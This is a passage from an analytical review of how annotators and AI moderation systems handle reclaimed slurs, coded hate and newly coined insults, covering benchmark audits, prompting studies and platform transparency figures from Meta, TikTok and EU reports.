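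Perspective scores only the text of a post, so the score is the same whoever wrote it and cannot match both sets of answers when they differ. But some of its errors had little to do with missing information about the author. It scored "I'm a big black b*tch and I love it!" 0.55 higher than the share of annotators who would report an insider for writing it, although the author is plainly describing herself.

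### Other annotation studies

An earlier study, *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024), found more agreement. It turned tweets by non-binary users into 109 templates and inserted eight slurs. Six gender-queer annotators judged the results, two for each version. They agreed 83% of the time when the author was presented as an insider and 69.5% of the time when presented as an outsider. They considered 15.5% of the insider versions harmful, compared with 82.4% of the outsider versions.

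Much of that contrast came from the instructions. Dorn and colleagues gave annotators a written definition of harm, and most of its criteria, including using a slur pejoratively and stereotyping a minority, applied only to authors outside the group. An annotator following the definition literally could judge the same sentence harmful from one author and acceptable from another. The high agreement is therefore better evidence that people can apply a shared rule than that they would have chosen it.

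The researchers also removed 88 cases in which one annotator saw harm and the other saw none. This is understandable in a dataset for testing language models, which needs clear answers, but platforms most need guidance on disputed posts like these.

In a pilot for *SLAyiNG*, a dataset of queer slang (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025), four of the researchers labelled 25 sentences. They agreed on harm 78% of the time and on whether the writer was an insider 53% of the time. After they discussed their differences and refined the guidelines, agreement rose to 88% on harm and 75% on insider status.

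Later, 33 volunteers labeled part of the dataset. They agreed fairly well with the lead annotator on harm (0.66 on Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure) but much less on the author's identity (0.22). Meta's exception for self-referential slurs depends on that same judgment.

In the largest of these studies, *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026) had 165 native speakers label 4,983 posts. Five people judged whether each post used LGBTQ+ terms "in a reclaimed way". Agreement (alpha) was 0.60 for Italian, 0.30 for Spanish and 0.16 for English. The annotators included people outside the LGBTQ+ community, so the figures don't measure disagreement among members alone.

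The Italian posts were easier partly because some words nearly always received the same label. In the test set, 451 of the 456 labels for "trans" were "not reclaimed", presumably because the word is usually an ordinary description. Annotators likewise labeled 104 of 121 English uses of "queer" as not reclaimed. A platform that treated "not reclaimed" as "hateful" would therefore remove a great deal of harmless speech. For a word like "queer", the label may even mean that reclamation has succeeded so well that people no longer notice it.

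English was also at a disadvantage because its posts came without users' profile descriptions, which were available for Italian and Spanish, and because it had the fewest reclaimed posts, only 147 of 1,711. When nearly every answer is "no", chance alone produces a lot of agreement, and a few disputed posts can lower alpha sharply.

### Why members disagree

IYKYK had only six annotators, so one unusual reader could affect the results, since each person belongs to five of the 15 pairs. The researchers give no margins of error for their alphas, so the difference between 0.06 and 0.15 may mean very little. Recruiting through AI networks could also have raised agreement, because the annotators were probably all highly educated, or lowered it, because they may have held unusually strong views about moderation. Still, a small sample makes alpha less precise but not necessarily lower, and the 70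 English annotators in MultiPRIDE produced a similarly low figure on a related question.

Missing context caused some of the disagreement. One post said certain women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One annotator recognized a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Some f-word posts were about cigarettes, and at least one b-word post was about a dog. The poster's profile or the rest of the conversation might have cleared up several of these cases.

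Not knowing the author's identity was probably not the main reason annotators disagreed, because they still disagreed when the researchers told them what to assume about it. This weakens the case for having software guess that identity. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, built a system that estimates whether a user is LGBTQ+ before judging the slur. Chance and colleagues oppose making such predictions because doing so supports surveillance. The benefit also looks doubtful, because most MultiPRIDE systems entered both with and without profile descriptions did worse with the descriptions.

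The interviews suggest that some disagreement would remain even if people could read the whole thread, because they differ over how the words affect people. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word and saw it as belonging more to gay men who are not trans. Interviewees who had labeled the b-word said that older speakers mostly use it as an insult, while younger ones are more likely to reclaim it. Both interviewees who discussed the n-word thought that only Black people should use it, but one added that a Black speaker could still use it to look down on someone of a lower class.

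Nobody yet knows how much of the disagreement each cause explains. Researchers could measure this by showing a larger group the same posts with and without the surrounding conversation, then repeating the task some weeks later. Disagreement that disappeared when people saw the conversation would be due to missing context, and how often people contradicted their own earlier answers would show how much was due to uncertainty.

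### Whether a majority can supply the correct label

Datasets usually need one label per post, and a majority vote is the obvious way to get it. When annotators disagree this much, the labels can depend more on the voting rule than on the posts. Suppose six annotators each want to report 24% of posts, independently of one another. Requiring a majority would mark about 3% of posts for reporting, while requiring only one annotator would mark about 81%.

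Real annotators are not fully independent, but Chance and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared Perspective with two voting rules. For n-word posts by supposed insiders, the distance between the tool and the annotators was 0.74 under majority voting and 0.27 when a single vote to report was enough. For the f-word, the distances were 0.69 and 0.28. An evaluator could therefore make Perspective look much better or worse by changing the voting rule, even with the same annotator answers.

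A majority vote is reasonable if voters have similar interests, but communities contain groups whose interests differ. Gay men could outvote trans people on the f-slur even if the word hurts trans people more. Letting any one member veto a word would be no fairer, because anyone who dislikes a reclaimed word could stop everyone else from using it. Dorn and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how many members must find a use harmful before it counts as harmful.

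Annotators can also settle disagreements by discussion instead of voting. For *TIDEs*, a dataset of transphobic posts, Lameiro, Dunagan and colleagues (2025) had four trans and nonbinary annotators meet to reach consensus. A meeting can correct a misreading, as when one person knows the song that a post refers to. It can also pressure annotators in the minority to give way, and the final label would look the same in both cases.

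It would help to ask members separately whether the author is attacking anyone and whether they want the post removed. More context and discussion can often bring people closer to a correct answer to the first question. But members who understand a post perfectly may still disagree about removing it, so if two of six would report it, a dataset should record that split instead of a single "no". The platform must then decide how many objections justify removal, which is a policy choice that labeling more examples cannot settle.

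## Tests of AI moderators on reclaimed, coded and new language

Google is retiring the Perspective API, and platforms are replacing such scoring tools with large language models. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether these models can tell reclaimed uses of slurs from derogatory ones. They reused the 300 posts that community members had labeled for Chance and colleagues. Those members often disagreed, so no model could have matched every annotator, and Chance and Chang graded each model against the majority label.

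### An audit of eight models

The audit paired four general-purpose models with four moderation systems from the same families and used Perspective as a baseline. The task was to label the slur in each post as reclaimed or derogatory. Three of the moderation systems can't produce those labels directly, so Chance and Chang converted their outputs into them.

| General-purpose model | Moderation system | Output that counted as "derogatory" |
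|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Omni-Moderation | The label itself |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaGuard 3 | "Unsafe" |
| Gemma 2 9B | ShieldGemma | Probability of a hate speech violation above 0.5 |
| WildLlama | WildGuard | "Harmful request" |

The researchers gave the general-purpose models and Omni-Moderation two prompts each. The plain prompt asked for a label, a brief reason and the context of the slur, such as a quotation or sarcasm. The longer prompt defined "reclaimed", "derogatory" and eight possible contexts, and told the model to assume the author belonged to the group. ShieldGemma works from a written policy, so the researchers instead added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard had only one version each.

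The audit's first main measure, F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of posts the model labeled "reclaimed" that really were, and recall is the share of reclaimed posts it found.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1, but a middling score can mean very little. The majority vote labelled about 59% of the posts as reclaimed, so a program that answered "reclaimed" every time would have a precision of 0.59, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.74.

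Cohen's kappa gives no credit for that trick. Like the alpha scores that researchers use for groups of annotators, it subtracts the agreement that luck would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A model that labels half the posts "reclaimed" would match the majority on 50% of posts by chance. If it actually matches on 60%, its kappa is 0.2. The program that always answers "reclaimed" has a kappa of 0.

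The models did badly, with kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs together. At those values, a model that labels half the posts "reclaimed" would agree with the majority on 45% to 65% of all posts. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation, both with the longer prompt, were more accurate than the program that always gives the same answer. Neither the general-purpose models nor the moderation systems were consistently better. Chance and Chang sensibly conclude from this spread that a reclaimed post's survival may depend on which vendor a platform uses.

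### Problems with the answer key

The plain prompt made the task harder for the models than for the annotators, who had been asked to suppose that the author was in the group. The prompt left this out, so a model that assumed the author was an outsider could lose marks for a reasonable answer.

The "derogatory" label was also too broad. Chance and Chang applied it wherever most annotators saw neither pride nor insular reclamation, which could include a post that only quotes a slur. The annotators had separately judged whether each use was derogatory, and those judgments would have made a better label.

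Kappa was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where nearly every system scored below zero and the best, Llama 3, reached only 0.04. Chance and Chang think current systems may serve Black users worst. That is plausible, since Perspective also had particular trouble with insiders' n-word posts. But some of the gap between slurs may reflect how the posts were written. DynaHate, a dataset that people wrote largely to fool hate speech classifiers, supplied 65 of the 100 b-word posts, 44 of the n-word posts and 32 of the f-word posts.

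The results for Omni-Moderation are also hard to interpret. The paper describes it as a tool that returns scores, yet reports labels and written reasons from it, and notes that it shares a base model with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o in effect produced those labels, the two best results in the audit are not independent.

### WildGuard and ShieldGemma

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, which gave it an F1 of 0 and the lowest accuracy of any system, 0.37. That accuracy implies that it passed roughly a tenth of the derogatory posts. But developers at the Allen Institute for AI built WildGuard mainly to judge what people ask chatbots to do, and this test used tweets. The result is a good reason not to use WildGuard on a comment section, but it is weak evidence about systems designed for social media. Chance and Chang also warn against reading it as a failure at WildGuard's intended job.

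ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 once its policy allowed reclaimed language. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts but only 0.06 for derogatory ones, a small improvement in telling them apart. Chance and Chang, however, argue that the new policy statement didn't help the model distinguish the two uses, because it lowered both scores in what they call a uniform shift.

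That improvement was uneven. For the n-word, scores fell by 0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for derogatory ones. For the b-word, they fell more for derogatory posts (0.05) than for reclaimed ones (0.02), the opposite of the intended effect. Unless the reclaimed posts were spread very unevenly across the three slurs, most of the overall benefit must have come from the f-word.

A better test would keep the original policy and raise the score at which a post counts as a violation. If that raised F1 by the same amount, the new statement had only made ShieldGemma more lenient. Chance and Chang are right that leniency has a drawback, since a platform that amends its policy this way will probably miss more real abuse. Even the improved F1 is below the 0.74 that a program would get by labeling every post "reclaimed".

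### Whether definitions helped

Definitions, or the instructions that came with them, changed many decisions. GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma gained between 0.11 and 0.27 in F1, while Llama 3 and WildLlama got worse. The effect on identifying the slur's context was also mixed. Gemma 2's accuracy rose from 0.25 to 0.41, but WildLlama's fell from 0.28 to 0.05, which is worse than random guessing among the eight contexts.

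Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify a decision more than how they make it. They found that the models' explanations repeated the wording of the definitions, even in explanations of why a post was derogatory. This is to be expected because a model that rejects the label "reclaimed" will write that the post shows no pride or camaraderie, and the researchers' method counted those words without accounting for the "no". A gain of 0.27 in F1 is also a substantial change in the decisions themselves.

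The audit can't show how much of the gain came from the definitions, because the longer prompt also told the models to assume the speaker was an insider. That instruction made the models' task more like the annotators'. Testing it separately would show whether the models needed a better definition of reclamation or only information about the speaker.

### Newer models

All eight audited models date from 2024 or earlier. The most direct evidence on a newer model comes from MultiPRIDE, the competition on reclaimed LGBTQ+ terms. *AVAHI at MultiPRIDE* (Alcántara, Garcia-Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system looked up each term in a glossary of reclaimed words, retrieved similar labeled posts, and gave both to Claude with the new post.

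Claude won the English contest with a macro-F1 of 0.64, according to Ferrando and colleagues. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for reclaimed posts and for all other posts. Reclaimed posts were so rare in English that always answering "not reclaimed" would score about 0.48. The organizers' baseline, a small model trained on the competition's labeled posts, scored 0.58. Claude did better than both, but it was still far from reliable.

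The same system scored lower than the baseline in Italian, 0.79 to 0.87. The baseline had trained on about 1,100 labeled Italian posts, and could have learned which words nearly always had the same label without understanding reclamation. Alcántara and colleagues also report that the system's average confidence stayed between 0.86 and 0.89 in every configuration, so it was of little use for detecting that the system was doing much worse in English.

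Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested more powerful models on a broader task. They collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and labeled them under its policy, which covers sexual and violent material, rudeness, intolerance and threats. They compared several models with Bluesky's own moderation. A thousand of the posts were a random sample, and the researchers judged only about 27 of these (2.7%) unsafe. The table converts the published precision and recall into approximate numbers of posts.

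| System | Unsafe posts found, out of about 27 | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 18 | 15 |
| Gemma 4 | 18 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 | 16 | 35 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 3 | 0 |

The models found far more unsafe posts than Bluesky had, but two of the three flagged more harmless posts than harmful ones. Gemini raised 15 false alarms per thousand posts, which would mean 15,000 a day on a platform with a million daily posts. The sample is also so small that a few posts could change the ranking.

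The researchers first gave the models short descriptions of each label, then added the reasons behind the policy and detailed rules for applying it. The detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. This supports giving models more than a one-line definition, but it is weaker evidence about slurs. Bluesky's staff apply the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats by hand, and Bluesky doesn't publish the rules they use. The researchers therefore took the detailed rules from the company that automates Bluesky's labels for sexual content, graphic media and self-harm.

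Gemini 3.5, the best model, did about as well with ten typical examples of each violation (an F1 of 0.59) as with the written policy (0.60). Labeling the posts with examples instead of the policy cost 2.7 times as much with Gemini and 32 times as much with GPT-5.6.

When the examples were chosen as the most similar to the new post, the models flagged too many posts, especially as rude. This was probably because the similar examples were all posts that Bluesky had already moderated. A model given ten close matches that are all violations is likely to flag the new post too. Alcántara and colleagues drew on a collection with both reclaimed and non-reclaimed posts, which is safer when a word has both uses.

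Majumdar and colleagues also tested Llama Guard 4 with Bluesky's policy in place of its own. Its F1 on random posts rose from 0.14 to 0.24, though the general-purpose model it came from still did much better, at 0.44. The improvement weakens a broader claim in Chance and Chang's audit, that the earlier LlamaGuard 3 is impossible to steer because its policy is fixed in training. Training on a fixed list of harms seems to make a model harder to redirect, but not impossible.

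People also had difficulty judging rudeness. When Gemma 4 labeled a post rude and another model, Qwen 3.5, labeled it safe, two of the researchers judged which decision was better. They agreed with each other only 40% of the time.

### Coded hate

Anyone can see a slur, even if they disagree about what it means, but a coded phrase has a second meaning that insiders recognize and others may miss. If an outsider objects, the writer can point to the ordinary words and deny having meant anything more. Researchers call such phrases dogwhistles, after the whistles pitched too high for people to hear.

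*Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) discusses "abdul", which some users of extremist platforms use as a coded insult for Muslims. It is also a name, so a moderator has to rely on context, as with the monkey emoji.

Telling a model what a dogwhistle is can help it interpret one. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist slang, describes a 2023 experiment in which Mendelsohn and colleagues asked a language model for the hidden meanings of terms from a glossary of about 300 dogwhistles. The model did better when the prompt defined the concept. But the researchers had already picked out the terms, while a moderator first has to notice that an ordinary-looking word might be a code.

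Emojis raise the same problem. *When Smiley Turns Hostile* (2025) replaced the sensitive words in 100 harmful requests with emojis and tested whether models would label the results harmful. GPT-4o recognized 87% of them, while the much smaller Llama 3 8B recognized only 41%. Because all 100 requests were harmful, a model that labeled every message with an emoji harmful would have scored 100%. A fair test of the monkey emoji would also need many harmless uses, such as posts with zoo photos.

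*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) studied Chinese customers who write their reviews in coded language. The researchers gave each model a definition of coded language and several examples. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1 score, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews but also raised more false alarms. Even with an accurate detector, a platform that treated coded language itself as a sign of hate would remove ordinary complaints about food.

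### A policy on antisemitism in the prompt

Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, made the most careful test of what policy text adds. They used 11,315 English tweets from 2019 to 2023 about Jews, Israel and antisemitism. Human annotators had judged 17% of them antisemitic under the definition of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body. Eight open models then classified the tweets with increasingly detailed prompts:

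1. No definition at all
2. The IHRA definition
3. The definition plus IHRA's list of contemporary examples
4. The same policy, with an instruction to think step by step
5. The same policy, with five specific steps to follow

Adding the definition alone left most models the same or slightly worse, and only one clearly improved. Adding IHRA's examples helped most models but hurt two. The general instruction to think step by step had mixed results.

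The five specific steps improved every model. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, reached an F1 of 0.66, which was 0.09 higher than with the policy alone. A program that called every tweet antisemitic would score about 0.29. On an earlier version of the dataset, Llama scored 0.73, compared with 0.70 for a GPT-3.5 model that other researchers had trained to detect antisemitism. The steps also nearly eliminated some models' refusals to answer when given hateful posts.

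Patel and colleagues then removed one step at a time to see which of them mattered. Three were useful for every model:

- looking for sarcasm, criticism, coded language, quotation and news reporting
- asking whether the author was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it
- judging the author's overall attitude toward Jews

Most models seemed to do slightly better without the step of checking the post against IHRA's definition. The useful steps all concern what the writer is doing with the words. Meta's exceptions for slurs largely depend on this too, so spelling out such questions may help an AI moderator more than another definition of a slur would. However, the researchers designed the steps for this one task and tested them on one dataset.

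Patel and colleagues examined 260 tweets that all eight models had misjudged. Some contained a typing error that turned "likes" into an anti-Jewish slur, and others mentioned the baseball player Kiké Hernández, whose name resembles the slur. More often, models flagged posts for offensive language or stereotypes, or misjudged quotations and news. All eight called a post antisemitic for saying that weapons made in Israel were used for genocide, though the annotators had not.

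Some of the models' apparent mistakes may have been the annotators' mistakes, or not mistakes at all. In one case, the annotators labeled a tweet antisemitic and the models did not. The tweet said that a French broadcaster had fired a Palestinian journalist for exposing Israel's crimes, and it is hard to see from the text alone why it was labeled antisemitic. The annotators could open links and images and read replies, whereas the models had only the text. In several other cases, a model's explanation cited a need for more context, and the researchers agreed.

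Patel and colleagues graded every model by IHRA's definition of antisemitism, though they did not endorse it. The definition's examples include calling the existence of a State of Israel a racist endeavor, and critics object that this restricts political speech. A high score shows that a model can apply IHRA's definition, which is useful only to a platform that wants that definition. The people Meta consulted on its "Zionist" rule were divided over a similar distinction between political speech and antisemitism.

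### Newly coined words

A policy can't define a word invented after it was written. In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether web search could supply the missing definitions. They compiled 974 Chinese expressions that look harmless but have acquired a harmful meaning. One is "Android", which some people use for a person they consider low-class, in contrast to iPhone owners.

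The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to pick out an unfamiliar expression, search for it and then judge the sentence. They tested it on 490 harmful sentences and 134 harmless ones, and split the harmful expressions by whether the model already knew them. The table gives the percentage of harmful sentences that each system caught, and only the last system in it could search.

| System | All | Known expressions | Unknown expressions |
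|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 57% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 62% | 71% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained without search | 88% | 91% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with search | 93% | 92% | 94% |

Cui and colleagues emphasize that their small model outperformed much larger ones. It beat Gemini 3 Flash by five sentences. Most of its improvement came from training, which raised detection from 62% to 88% without search. Search added five points overall and nine for unknown expressions, where it should help.

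A phrase that translates as "spring mountain philosophy" appeared after a television gala in February 2024 and mocks people who scheme against their colleagues. The original small model's training data ended in October 2023, so it gave a false meaning and misjudged a sentence containing the phrase. The version with search found the real meaning. Search also improved the explanations for some correct decisions. Without it, the trained model rightly flagged a pun on "mentally ill" but explained it as an insult for emotionally distant people, which would be of little use to a user who appealed.

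However, the test probably overstates how much web search helps. Cui and colleagues decided whether an expression was harmful by checking whether the first page of Google results showed a harmful meaning, so a model that searches the web sees much the same evidence they used to set the right answer. Another language model wrote the example sentences, which may make an insult more obvious than real posts do.

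The harmless sentences were probably too easy as well. The published figures imply that the model with search wrongly flagged only about two of the 134, but these sentences seem to have contained new expressions with friendly meanings, such as an abbreviation for "forever the best". Testing whether the model leaves up a review of an Android phone would be harder and more important.

Some answers also depended on Chinese law and custom. Distributing gay films is illegal in China, so the researchers counted it as an error when their model recognized a coded term for such films but judged the sentence safe. A platform elsewhere would probably keep that sentence. A moderator can use search to learn what a word means, but the platform still has to decide whether to forbid that meaning.

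Recognizing an insult is also easier than understanding it. *CNeo-Bench* (2026) tested 18 models on defining new Chinese expressions, and the best, Kimi-K2.5, scored 68%. That score isn't exactly comparable with the 93% on the other test, which used different words. But a reader can often tell from an angry sentence that an unknown word is an insult without knowing whom it insults, and applying the Hateful Conduct policy requires knowing the target. Fewer such tests exist for English-speaking communities, though researchers could build one from the 1,204 sentences in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026), which use 118 queer terms.

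### What benchmarks leave out

Most of these tests give a model one post by an unknown author, though a moderator would learn a great deal from the author's other posts. A monkey emoji under one footballer's photo may be an innocent joke, but a moderator could rule that out after seeing that the same person had left it under the photos of 40 Black footballers. A short profile is a poor substitute for that history. Tedeschini and Fasulo built a system that guesses authors' identities, and it recognized reclaimed slurs about as well as one that read only the text.

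Benchmarks usually leave out the audience too. "My cholo" can be affectionate between friends and insulting to a stranger, and the only way to tell may be from how the two people normally talk to each other. Majumdar and colleagues judged each Bluesky post without its thread, and acknowledge that the missing context matters most for labels such as "rude". Adding the conversation would make benchmarks more realistic, but researchers would have to collect many more people's posts and still couldn't see private conversations.

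Benchmarks also become outdated. The tweets Patel and colleagues used end in April 2023, and the MultiPRIDE posts date from 2020 to 2022. A later model may have been trained on articles explaining the slang of those years, or on the benchmark itself. Cui and colleagues found that newer models generally did better on the Chinese expressions they tested, which they attribute to more recent knowledge. If they are right, newer models will keep scoring higher on old slang even if they are no better at handling slang that appears after their training.

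Search doesn't entirely solve this, because somebody has to explain a word online before a model can look it up. Cui and colleagues left out any expression whose harmful meaning had not yet reached the first page of results. That was a reasonable way to avoid calling harmless words toxic, but their test therefore doesn't cover an insult's first days or weeks, when only the people using it and the people it targets know what it means. Researchers could test that period by freezing a model and its search results on a set date, then collecting words that appear afterward and asking the targeted communities what those words mean.

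## AI enforcement in use on large platforms

Researchers can test a model only on posts they have collected. Platforms run their own models on billions of posts and rarely let outsiders check the results, so most public knowledge of AI moderators in use comes from the companies themselves, some press reports and the statistics that European law requires.

### Meta's move to language models

Meta started cautiously. In 2025 it said that language models could outperform its existing classifiers in early tests, as Social Media Today reported. Meta asked the models for second opinions on flagged posts. It also used them to remove posts from the human review queues when it was sure the posts broke no rules, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. This gives reviewers more time for difficult posts, but it is risky with coded hate. If a model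 misclassifies a monkey emoji as a harmless joke, it may clear the post before any person reads it.

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use AI much more in enforcement over the next few years (Meta, 2026). It would deploy more advanced systems wherever they consistently outperformed its current methods, and rely less on outside vendors. People would still write the rules and make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts.

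Meta also claimed in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that the new systems understand "rapidly changing and regionally-specific code words, emoji meanings, and slang". It said they cover the languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the older systems covered about 80 languages. Because the 98% is a share of people, many small languages could still be missing, and the systems may judge content poorly in some languages they do cover.

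The announcement gave no accuracy figure for slang or for any language. Meta's example of the systems' grasp of nuance was a fake sporting goods shop, which the AI recognized from a real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. Its other early results were also about deception or sex:

- The AI stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.
- It found twice as much forbidden sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.
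- User reports of accounts impersonating the most imitated celebrities fell by over 80%.

These results are impressive, but they come from tasks where people mostly agree on the right answer, such as whether an account belongs to a particular celebrity. They are weak evidence of how well AI would handle reclaimed slurs, which even members of the targeted group disagree about.

The Oversight Board's four co-chairs cautiously welcomed Meta's plan. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues hoped it would lead to fewer wrongful removals, clearer explanations to users and better moderation in languages that platforms have neglected. They also thought AI could spare reviewers some of the most disturbing material. But they warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humor and coded language, and that it may be biased or adapt too slowly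 in a crisis. They asked Meta to publish test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

Meta says its systems handle coded language well, but the co-chairs list it as a weakness. The co-chairs' view may be slightly out of date, since Gemini 3 Flash did well in the Chinese test of new expressions, though that result covers only harmful sentences.

The Financial Times reported that by June 2026 language models had taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people, and that Meta wanted at least 90% automation for some types of violation by the end of the year (summarized in Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*). Meta's moderation staff for the EU fell from about 7,700 in March to roughly 5,900 by August, according to Drecksler (2026), who edits a trade newsletter.

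Some Meta employees told the Financial Times that the rollout of AI moderation was too fast and had too little oversight. One said the models still removed harmless posts or quietly hid them from other users, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that critics inside the company also said it lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, which Meta denies. The anonymous employees may oppose automation because it threatens jobs, but Meta could answer the complaint about measurement fairly easily by publishing its measurements.

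### What an average can hide

Meta told the Financial Times that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. If so, at Meta's scale they would spare many people a wrongful removal. But an average over all decisions can improve while performance in one small category gets much worse.

Suppose human reviewers judge one million posts and get 50,000 wrong. A model with 13% fewer errors would get 43,500 wrong. Suppose also that 5,000 of the posts contain reclaimed slurs that the rules allow, and that the reviewers wrongly remove 1,500 of these while the model removes all 5,000.

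| Invented example | Decisions | Errors by people | Errors by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed slurs | 5,000 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Everything else | 995,000 | 48,500 | 38,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 43,500 |

The company could truthfully announce 13% fewer errors even though the error rate for reclaimed slurs has risen from 30% to 100%. Those posts make up only 0.5% of decisions, so 10,000 fewer mistakes elsewhere outweigh the 3,500 additional ones. Meta's models may handle reclaimed slurs better than its reviewers, who handled the Arabic post about queer life badly, but the 13% figure doesn't show whether they do.

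The comparison also depends on who decides what counts as an error. Meta checks its models against its most experienced reviewers, and according to The Decoder, the models learned from reviewers' past decisions. If experienced reviewers habitually remove a word whose meaning has changed, a model that copies them will be scored as correct, as it would have been for removing "tugeges" while that word was on the slur list.

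It also matters which model Meta tested, because an advantage measured with one model may not carry over to another. The company had been using Google's Gemini for moderation but then told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark.

### Meta's published error rates

Meta regularly publishes its precision, which is the share of its removals that were correct. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff sample posts Meta has acted on and label each one as violating or not. Sometimes two people label the same post, and a third settles any disagreement.

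Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first global figures for the share of removals that were correct, just over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026 they were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). About one removal in 11 on Facebook was therefore still a mistake. Meta's figure of under 0.1% is much lower because it measures mistaken removals against everything posted.

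The trend counts in favor of the new systems. Meta gave half its review work to language models without any visible rise in the share of removals that were wrongful, and on Instagram that share fell from about 13% to 8%. Other changes may have contributed, and the measure doesn't count violations that Meta leaves up. It also combines all languages and most kinds of violation, so, like the average in the invented example, it can hide poor results in a single language or category.

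Meta estimates what it misses by measuring prevalence, the share of content views that go to material breaking a rule. It credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. But Meta had said in March that it would start using AI to measure prevalence as well, and that its next reports would reflect this, so some of the fall could come from the change in measurement. Something similar had just happened on Instagram, where the prevalence of nudity appeared to rise after Meta changed how it trained the reviewers who label the samples.

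Using AI both to enforce a rule and to measure how often it is broken could be a more serious problem for coded hate. If both models fail to recognize an insult, it will stay up and the official prevalence figure will still look good.

### What European reports add

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first reports in a standard format, which cover the second half of 2025. The platforms calculated the accuracy figures themselves, and the figures cover all automated moderation, including older classifiers.

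| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook reported 100% accuracy, but its recall was 52%, so it missed almost half of all violations. Both figures can be true because most posts are harmless. If 1,000 of a million posts were violations, a system with Facebook's precision and recall would miss 480 of them and wrongly flag about 22 harmless posts. It would still classify 99.95% of posts correctly, which rounds to 100%.

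The table can't be used to rank the platforms, because they evidently measured different things. TikTok's three figures are consistent with each other only if about 96% of the posts it checked broke the rules, while Facebook's are consistent only if about 1% or fewer did. TikTok probably tested its system mostly on posts it already suspected, which would make high recall much easier to achieve. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same set of posts, because its precision and recall would imply an accuracy of about 90% or more. YouTube's recall would mean that its systems find only three of every 2,000 violations, so YouTube probably defines recall in some unusual way.

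The breakdown by language is also incomplete. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, but X covered only seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest reported by neither. Even with full compliance, the breakdown would miss content such as the Berlin video in which a user reclaimed a Turkish slur, because Turkish is not an official EU language.

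Trujillo and colleagues also found that outsiders cannot reliably count how many moderation decisions are made by machines. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but did not mark a single decision as fully automated in the EU's public database of moderation decisions. X marked nearly all of its decisions in the database as made without automation, although it supposedly made them on the day the content appeared.

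TikTok is more open about how much it automates. It removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Drecksler (2026) in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*. It had 3,738 human moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

For the previous six months, TikTok reported about 112 million removals, 93.8% of them automated, and a precision of 97.6% for its automated decisions, according to Social Media Today. Those figures imply about 2.5 million wrongful automated removals. Worldwide, TikTok restored 8.4 million of the 175 million videos it removed in the last quarter of 2025, or 4.8%, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The restored total includes videos removed by human moderators but omits wrongly removed videos that were never restored.

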